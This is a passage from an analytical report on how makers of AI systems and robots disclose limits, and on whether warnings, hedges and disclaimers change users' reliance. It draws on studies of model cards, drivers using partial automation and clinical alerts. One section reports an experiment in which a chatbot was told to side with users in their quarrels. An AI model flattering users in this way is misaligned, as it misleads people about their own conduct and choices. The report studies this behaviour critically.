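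*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) used a keyword search to examine the cards of models that anyone can download. It found terms about information security in the cards of 288 models, about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in 256, and about harmful bias in 183. The subjects covered depended more on who had developed the model than on how popular it was or how it worked. But a keyword shows only that a card mentions a subject. Safety sections often warned that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing the tests, the failures observed or the conditions under which safety gets worse.

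Users also get little advice on what to do. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compared ethical guidelines with actual cards and found that nearly all the recommended cards discussed bias and performance limits but lacked a full risk assessment. When cards did include advice on reducing risks, it was to do a further risk assessment or retrain the model for the user's own purpose. That may be reasonable for a large company, but a small one can't follow it.

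*Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) looked for child safety information on 14 widely used image and video generators. Among those with cards, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety and child sexual abuse material. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card. Their makers may still have good safeguards, but outsiders have no card to check for them.

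Most system cards concentrate on the model and leave out the controls around it, such as logins, isolation from other systems, activity logs and limits on the number of requests, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025). Those controls can matter as much as the model. For example, users can judge whether Mythos 5's conduct in AISI's test could happen in an ordinary office only if they know that its filters were off during the test.

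It is less clear whether disclosure is getting worse overall. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Xiong, Liang and Bommasani (2025) report that major developers' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index covered 13 companies, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* explains that the 2025 index used different criteria and rated some companies for the first time, so part of the fall may come from how transparency was measured. The companies were especially secretive about how people use their models after release. Without that information, a downstream provider can't tell whether its own use is a common one that the developer has watched for months or one that hardly anybody has tried.

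Better forms for reporting test scores would help to a limited extent. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a common format for results now scattered across many publications. It deliberately doesn't indicate whether a score is good enough, because that depends on the use and the country. An error rate of 2% may be acceptable for suggesting recipes but not for checking prescriptions. The model's developer can therefore supply the score and the test conditions, but the firm that builds the product has to decide what score is acceptable and write the notice to users.

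For the delivery company's customer-service agent, the entry might read: "We tested this agent in November 2026 on 3,000 questions about orders, in English, at medium effort and with filters on. It answered 12 wrongly. We have not tested it in other languages." The effort setting belongs with the version number, because a model such as Gemini 4 Carbon guesses more often at some settings than at others.

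### A robot manual from 2026

Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms, sells a kit called the AI Accelerator for adding AI programs to its arms. Universal Robots' *Validity and Responsibility* is a page from the kit's manual as it stood in June 2026. Its readers are integrators, the people who build the arm and the kit into a working application. Here it is next to FDA's invented card and its accompanying summary:

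| Part | Universal Robots' page | FDA's Disease X example |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | None | Age, recording device and length of recording; pacemakers only as a study exclusion |
| Threshold | None | Over 22; ten seconds; four named devices |
| How to recognise it | None | An error message if the recording fails a quality check |
| What goes wrong | Unspecified risks | Wrong follow-up after a false result |
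| What to do | Assess the risks, choose the right safety settings, validate the application, write instructions | Follow up positive results; don't rely on a negative one if the patient is at high risk |
| Remaining risk | None | The program misses 16% of patients with the disease |
| Version and date | None | 1.0.1, December 2023 |

The comparison is a little unfair, because the page is meant to allocate responsibility, and a manual may give physical limits such as temperature in another chapter. Universal Robots also has a good reason to leave validation to the integrator. It can't know whether a customer will use the arm to pack apples or load a furnace, and the two need very different safety measures.

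But a company that sells a component knows what it has tested. It could add a line such as "we tested object recognition at light levels of 300 to 1,000 lux, with objects of at least 5 cm, and have not tested it on transparent objects". (These figures are invented.) The page now tells integrators that they must validate the application, but not where to start. The added line would show them which tests to run first.

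### Short notices and complete ones

The EU wants instructions to be both concise and complete, which is hard for a complicated system. If the robot's engineers list 20 factors with five levels each, there are 4,750 pairs of levels. If they have tested 60% of these pairs, a complete list of the untested ones would have 1,900 lines, too many for someone loading a pizza to read.

The operational profile helps to keep the notice short, because most of the 1,900 pairs will hardly ever occur. One sentence covers all the untested conditions that the robot met in its first January: "Do not send the robot out in snow, in heavy rain, or in any rain after dark." But frequency can't be the only criterion, because some rare conditions do great harm. A sensible rule is to include a limit if ignoring it could injure somebody and the reader can act on it. The warning about pacemakers would clearly qualify.

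The short notice can also be stricter than the full one. The company's design document forbids rain with light below 2,000 lux. Restaurant staff don't carry light meters and can judge "after dark" more easily, but a gloomy afternoon can also fall below 2,000 lux, so "only in full daylight if it is raining" would be safer. This excludes some trips the robot could have made, much as the four-hour rule excludes 16 hours in which a Patriot might still have tracked a Scud. The company must not simplify the notice by making it more permissive, as it did when it shortened its list of tested conditions to "all weather".

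The restaurant's manager can get the long version, with every tested condition, the number of trips and the failures. FDA encourages digital labels with expandable sections because research has found them easier to digest. The staff could get the short notice on the robot's lid, and a message on their tablet when they try to send the robot out in the rain at dusk. That message should give only the condition and the action, such as "Raining and nearly dark. Use a courier," because IMDRF is concerned that complex information may overburden users in an emergency.

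When a company splits its disclosure into a short notice and a long version, it can hide embarrassing limits in the long version, which fewer people open. A regulator can check for this by reading the short notice alone and asking whether someone who follows it would ever use the system in a condition that the long version excludes.

### Saying that a condition is untested

A company can know three things about a condition: that the system works in it, that it fails in it, or neither. Common phrases blur them:

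| Phrase | What the reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|
| "Performance may vary in adverse weather" | Which weather, and how badly the robot does in it |
| "Not recommended in snow" | Whether tests went badly or nobody ran any |
| "No failures reported in snow" | Whether the robot made 10,000 trips in snow or none |
| "Validated for adults" | Whether anyone tried it on children, and what "validated" means |

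The last phrase is especially risky for AI. The FDA notes that AI developers often use "validation" for a training step in which they tune the model, and asks medical device makers to avoid that usage.

A clearer notice would be "We have not tested the robot in snow, so we do not know how often it fails there. Keep it indoors." This gives staff an honest account of the evidence and an instruction they don't have to interpret. The company also shouldn't write "the robot is unsafe in snow" unless it has found that out. A user who sees the robot get through one snowy evening might conclude that the company exaggerates and stop believing its other warnings.

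If there is only a little evidence, the notice should give the amount. After 100 trips in dry snow without a failure, the company could write: "We had no failures in 100 trips in dry snow, so up to 3 in 100 could still fail. We have not tested in slush." The company can also include an inference if it labels it as one: "We tested in 1 mm and 3 mm of rain an hour and expect the same results in between." An inference beyond the tested range, like the one NASA's engineers made with Crater, needs a much stronger warning.

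Stating how many patients were tested in each group also shows which gaps are serious. FDA's example card includes a warning that only 10% of participants were under 40, so the program's performance in that group may not be "fully characterized". That is still 2,500 of the 25,000 patients in the test. If a fifth of them had the disease, the share of cases that the program finds in this group is known to within about three percentage points. The card has no such warning about Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, who made up 0.3% of the test, or about 75 people. The summary gives a detection rate of 83.6% for this group, but if a fifth of them, or 15 people, had the disease, the true rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 95%. FDA left the margins of error blank because the example is fictitious, and tells companies to fill them in. With both margins filled in, a doctor could see that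 the detection rate is much less certain for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders than for people under 40.

A company that admits to gaps in its testing can look worse than a competitor that says nothing. Standard forms reduce this problem. If every maker of delivery robots had to report "works", "fails" or "not tested" for rain, snow, darkness and slopes, along with the number of trips, users would notice a blank as easily as an admitted gap.

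A form can't list conditions that nobody has thought of, but the company can still tell users that such conditions exist and roughly how often to expect them. The Good-Turing estimate from the robot's log is 5%, so the notice could end: "About one in twenty of the robot's calls for help will involve something we have not seen before. If it does something strange, press the red button, move it off the pavement and call us." The estimate holds only for the district and season the log covers, so this line also needs a date.

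## Whether users understand and act on stated limits

A notice such as "Do not send the robot out in snow" prevents an accident only if the person loading the robot notices it, reads it, understands it, believes it, remembers it when snow falls and acts on it. If 80% of the staff who reach each of these six stages get through it, only about 26% (0.8⁶) will keep the robot indoors. When the company compared a warning with new treads, it assumed that 60% of customers would follow the warning, which would require about 92% to get through each stage.

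Researchers rarely follow a warning through all six steps. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of people using AI for tasks. All 18 looked at whether people relied on the AI's answers, but only six looked at whether people checked the answers, and only two at whether people doubted them. The evidence on where warnings fail therefore has to come from several kinds of product.

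### Noticing and reading

Few people read long documents before they buy or sign up for a product. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that gave the company their first-born child. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) examined software shoppers' browsing records and found that one or two in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement. Staff will probably read a sticker on the robot's lid much more often, partly because they have to lift the lid.

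People also say they read more than they do. In one of the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, 404 people answered medical questions with or without an AI search engine. Those who had it said they had drawn on their own reading of the linked sources for about two thirds of the questions, but they opened a link for only about a third. Some seem to have read only the sources' titles.

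Surveys probably overstate how often people check AI answers, for the same reason. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and only 39 said they never checked an answer. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) also surveyed Americans, and 75% of the 890 who gave a usable answer said they checked at least sometimes. About one in nine said they checked when a result looked suspicious, which doesn't protect them against a mistake that looks plausible.

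### Understanding

Warren and colleagues also showed eight people a chatbot's answer about a medicine, marked with a confidence level such as 85%. Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that a very confident chatbot had already double-checked, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is, but someone who thinks the chatbot has already double-checked will check less than someone who takes the figure as the chance that the answer is right.

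In a much larger experiment, 5,151 people each saw one conversation about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong, and the wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 on average, and answers marked as low confidence at 3.62. So people thought even the answers marked as low confidence were more likely right than wrong. The experiment measured people's opinions of the answers but not whether they would act on them.

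### Believing a warning and ignoring it

Kelley and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" therefore tells most readers something they already believe.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this warning on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then received advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Half of them also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. They gave the advice little weight even without the warning, so the warning could not have reduced its influence much. The margin of error was also wide enough that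 the study could have missed a substantial effect in either direction.

A more specific warning can change what people believe without clearly changing what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel in their lives. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the user's side. Some participants saw a banner above the chat throughout. A banner stating only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong reduced their trust in its morals by 0.18 standard deviations and their trust in its performance by 0.11. But participants remained about as sure that they had been in the right, and about as unwilling to make amends.

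This gap between belief and action is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The estimated effect of the warning on how right people felt they were was 0.08 standard deviations, but the data are compatible with an effect of up to 0.19, as large as the effect on trust. The result also concerns flattery, which may work by making people feel understood whether or not they trust the flatterer. A warning about factual errors, such as wrong dates or doses, might have more effect.

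### Drivers who treat the car as self-driving

Drivers with partial automation have to supervise the car at all times, and their manuals tell them so. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed about 600 American owners who regularly used such systems (*Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, 2022). It found that 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving, as did 42% of those with Tesla's Autopilot and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

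IIHS suspects that design and marketing contributed. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its advertisements showed them clapping along to a song. But the survey can't separate these causes from differences between the owners. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) caution in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* that the three groups of owners differ, with most Super Cruise owners over 50, and that the results may not generalise.

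A system's name has some effect by itself. Teoh (2020), also at the Institute, surveyed about 2,000 drivers on five systems, giving their names but not their makers. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the others. One of the others was "Super Cruise", whose users later turned out to be the most relaxed, so a driver's own experience with a system probably outweighs its name in the end.

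In a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Singer and Jenness (2020) briefed 90 people on the same car. Half heard its system called "AutonoDrive" and were told mostly what it could do, while the other half heard it called "DriveAssist" and were told mostly about its limits. The AutonoDrive group expected more of the system. Because the name and the emphasis changed together, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

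Users can also forget a good briefing. Beggiato and colleagues (2015) followed 15 people through ten drives with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Drivers tended to forget limits that they had read about but never encountered. This is a problem for warnings about rare conditions, because the rarer the condition, the longer users have to remember the warning without a reminder. Restaurant staff who read the robot's notice in July may have forgotten its warning about snow by January.

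An earlier simulator study by Beggiato and Krems (2013) gives companies some reason to worry less about admitting limits. Of the 51 drivers, those told about the system's failures beforehand did not lose trust when the failures occurred. Trust fell among those whose description of the system had omitted the failures.

Reminders in the car don't depend on drivers' memory. In 2024 the Institute reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month. Autopilot warned them 3,858 times to pay attention, and they nearly always responded before the warning escalated. Over the weeks escalations became rarer, but drivers also did other things more often while driving, having learned how long they could look away. The reminders got them to touch the wheel on time but didn't always keep them watching the road.

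IIHS found that most drivers who had received such reminders thought them helpful. About 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said their system had at some point switched off and would not restart. Some of them had mistaken a temporary pause for a lockout, which is meant to correct drivers' misunderstandings.

### When an AI model says it is not sure

A language model can warn users about a single answer by hedging. The experiment with 404 people and an AI search engine tested such hedges. The AI answered four of the eight questions correctly. For two groups, the researchers added a hedge to a random half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's unclear, but...").

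| Group | Same answer as the AI's | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% |
| AI without hedging | 81% | 64% |
| AI with first-person hedging | 75% | 73% |
| AI with impersonal hedging | 78% | 68% |

Only the first-person hedge clearly improved accuracy over no hedging, and it raised accuracy only to about the level of people without the AI. People with the unhedged AI searched the web for 19% of the questions, compared with 93% for people without the AI. Within the first-person group, people searched more often when the answer contained a hedge (34%) than when it didn't (23%).

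The hedges helped even though they didn't indicate which answers were wrong, because the AI was wrong half the time and nearly any extra doubt was useful. If an AI is right 95% of the time, random hedges mostly lead people to check correct answers. For hedges to help in that case, the model has to hedge where it is likely to be wrong, which is hard for models that guess when they lack the information to answer.

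Marking uncertainty in finer detail doesn't necessarily work better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of displaying a model's uncertainty. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often but didn't help them find its errors. Marking the uncertainty of relations between facts made them open fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

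Models have largely stopped adding medical disclaimers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released from 2022 to 2025 each of 500 medical questions three times. They counted statements that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice.

| Year of release | Answers with a disclaimer |
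|---|---|
| 2022 (one model) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

They did not count advice to see a doctor, and they queried the models through a programming interface, where users don't see any standing notice on the developer's website. Their 2025 figure for medical images, 1.05%, looks wrong. One of the four models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, included disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image, which would put the average across the four models near 10%.

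The experiments with general warnings suggest that putting disclaimers in every medical answer, as Sharma and colleagues want, would change little. The old disclaimers were also in the wrong places. In 2022 the model added one to 81% of its answers about mental health but to only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a wrong dose can poison someone. Telling users to confirm the dose with a pharmacist would probably do more good than telling them that the model isn't a doctor.

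### Checking without finding the mistake

Even people who doubt an answer and try to check it may fail. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) looked at questions on which a chatbot was initially wrong. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to answer these correctly, and people who knew more about chatbots were more likely to. Opening more outside web pages made no clear difference.

The best-known experiment on using AI beyond its limits involved 758 management consultants at the Boston Consulting Group in 2023. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some of them GPT-4, some GPT-4 plus training in writing prompts, and the rest no AI. On tasks that suited the model, the consultants with AI produced work that was about 40% higher in quality. The researchers also designed a business problem to be too hard for GPT-4. Solving it required combining a spreadsheet with notes from interviews. According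 to Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), 84.5% of the consultants without AI solved it, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* gives the average drop as 19 percentage points.

The training seems to have made things worse, since the lower figure in the 2023 working paper is for the trained group. The training taught consultants how to get more out of the model and may have made them more confident in it.

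The journal version of the experiment appeared only in March 2026, as Harvard's D3 Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) notes, and the model it tested is now outdated. Current models could probably solve that problem. But people still have trouble spotting fluent mistakes, as later studies with stronger models found. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. Those who could consult GPT-4o advice containing planted errors diagnosed significantly worse than those whose advice had none, although about 30% of the physicians never consulted the advice.

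Users can also fail to benefit from a model that gives correct answers. Blanchard and colleagues summarise a trial by Bean and colleagues (2026), in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. On their own, the models, including GPT-4o, identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no more often than people using whatever they normally would. Even an honest statement of the models' test accuracy would have badly misled these users about how likely they were to identify a relevant condition with a model's help.

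Training on a system's limits may work better than training on how to write prompts. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), pupils who had attended a short workshop handled a language model better in a science task. But the study took place in a single school, tested pupils only two days after the workshop, and compared whole classes, which may already have differed.

### Overreliance and disuse

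Overreliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong. The opposite error, called underreliance or disuse, is ignoring advice that is right. A warning that only makes people more suspicious reduces overreliance but increases underreliance.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) measured both. In the study, 400 people answered difficult logic questions, saw advice from GPT-4o that was right half the time, and could then change their answers. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem. A second group saw the model's least certain words highlighted in red and pink, and a third got an argument that implied an answer without stating it. The first two columns of figures below cover only cases in which a person initially disagreed with the advice, and the last two are calculated from them.

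| Version | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Good decisions if advice is right 50% of the time | If right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 55% | 64% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 64% | 70% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 57% | 53% |
| Implied answer | 58% | 63% | 61% | 59% |

Highlighting looks slightly better than plain advice when the model is right half the time, and clearly worse when the model is right 90% of the time. So a warning that helped users of an unreliable model can harm users of a more accurate version. The drops in how often users followed correct advice might be due to chance, but they are the reason to test a warning again after an update.

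The reminder worked best for these questions, which seems to contradict the trial with medical students. The reminder and the medical students' warning both told people what to do, so that doesn't explain the difference. The reminder's benefit was barely statistically significant, and it didn't appear in a second task, in which people estimated the number of beans in a jar. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* also warns that people may learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer over time, which a ten-minute experiment can't measure.

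In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of conversations with ChatGPT, students ignored a correct suggestion and then answered wrongly in 14.6% of attempts. They followed incorrect suggestions less often.

Hospitals have the longest experience with people ignoring warnings because they get too many. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of computers that warn doctors about prescriptions and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Many overrides were sensible because the alert didn't apply to the patient. But Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 clinicians and found that each additional reminder during a visit made a clinician about 30% less likely to accept one. If the same held for the robot's staff, showing them five messages per order on the tablet instead of one would make them about a quarter as likely to act on the one about snow (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24).

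### General warnings and specific ones

Ignoring a general warning can be reasonable. The delivery company's customer-service agent answered 12 of 3,000 test questions wrongly, or one in 250. If checking an answer takes two minutes, someone who follows the advice to "check all answers" will spend over eight hours, on average, for each mistake found, and few people will do this.

Suppose that six of the 12 mistakes came from the 60 questions about orders paid for with two cards. A notice that says "Check answers about orders paid with two cards" directs people to answers of which one in ten is wrong. They will find a mistake every 20 minutes, and they can trust the other answers, since only one in 490 of those is wrong. The specific notice reduces both overreliance and disuse, but the company can write it only after examining its test results by type of question.

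In a study of 225 people who used AI to detect fake reviews, classify satellite images and identify birds, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) found that descriptions of where the AI tended to fail helped people catch its errors and led them to rely on it more where it was accurate. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects and that specific ones look promising. They also note that no study in their review compared, within the same experiment, how closely people scrutinise different kinds of content.

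Making answers easier to check also helps. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that citing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. One participant praised a long explanation by saying "I would put this on my homework and submit it".

Kelley and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, advise developers to avoid vague, repeated warnings and to give clear advice on checking. They base this on an exercise in which people highlighted the words they liked or found helpful in sample notices. People liked "double-check for accuracy" and disliked reminders that AI gets things wrong, but the researchers did not test whether the preferred notices made anyone check.

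Better evidence comes from the warnings that Google's Chrome browser shows when a connection to a website may not be secure. Felt and colleagues (2015) redesigned the warning page to use simpler words and make going back the obvious choice. The share of users who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points. The researchers had also hoped that users would understand the threat better, but reported that they had failed at this. A warning can therefore change what users do without improving their understanding, if it appears at the moment of choice and makes the safe action the easy one. The message on the restaurant's tablet, "Raining and nearly dark. Use a courier," works in the same way, especially if the button underneath calls the courier.

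The strongest warnings prevent the user from continuing. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions. Doctors complied with 34% of the most severe alerts where the computer displayed all alerts alike, and with 100% where it sorted alerts by severity, because there it did not let them continue with the order.

### Whether mandated disclosure works

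Many duties to inform users, such as those in the EU AI Act, assume that people will use the information they receive. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider dispute this in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), arguing that most people don't want to study unfamiliar decisions and that many can't understand the disclosures they receive. Even a good disclosure competes for attention with all the others a person sees in a day. Legislators still keep adding more, because disclosure costs the government little and offends hardly anyone. A disclosure requirement can then take the place of a rule that would have worked.

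The evidence on privacy policies and licence agreements supports the critics of disclosure, as does the Patriot message, which reached its readers but did not help them. Ibrahim and colleagues share the worry that disclosure could replace better rules. They warn that labels on flattering chatbots may offer a false sense of protection while the chatbots stay the same.

Some warnings change behaviour. Brewer and colleagues (2016) put either pictures of the harms of smoking or ordinary text warnings on the cigarette packs of 2,149 American smokers. Over four weeks, 40% of those with pictures tried to quit, compared with 34% of the others. Bertrand and Morse (2011) gave payday borrowers a short comparison showing how the fees on such a loan add up in dollars over several months, and borrowing fell by about 11%.

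Supporters of disclosure often cite a third example that is now in doubt. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20% after Los Angeles made restaurants display hygiene grades in their windows. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reanalysed the data and found no convincing evidence that the grades had caused the fall. An earlier salmonella outbreak in the region had distorted the comparison.

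The two sides are mostly describing different kinds of disclosure. The successful warnings were short, appeared when the person was about to act, and concerned a choice the person already understood. Even so, the pictures on cigarette packs led only six smokers in a hundred to try to quit. Ben-Shahar and Schneider mainly criticize long documents about complicated choices, and they seem right that nobody should count on ordinary users to read those.

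A long document can still be useful if someone other than the user reads it. The restaurant's manager may ignore the robot's full list of tested conditions, but an insurer or a city council might compare it with a competitor's and refuse to cover or license the robot in snow. That is a reason to publish the full list, but not to treat publication as a warning to the person who loads the robot.

A company can still be held responsible when its own notices conflict. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which an airline's chatbot misled a customer while another page of the airline's website had the correct information. The Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. Customers who already have an answer from the company have little reason to check it against another page.

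The delivery company can test its own notice without settling the general dispute. It could put staff through a mock shift in which the tablet reports snow and no robot actually leaves the shop. Half the staff would see only the sticker on the lid, and the other half would also see a message on the tablet. If 40% of the first group and 25% of the second tried to send the robot out, about 150 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The company should run part of the test some months after staff first read the notice, because they will need to remember it then.
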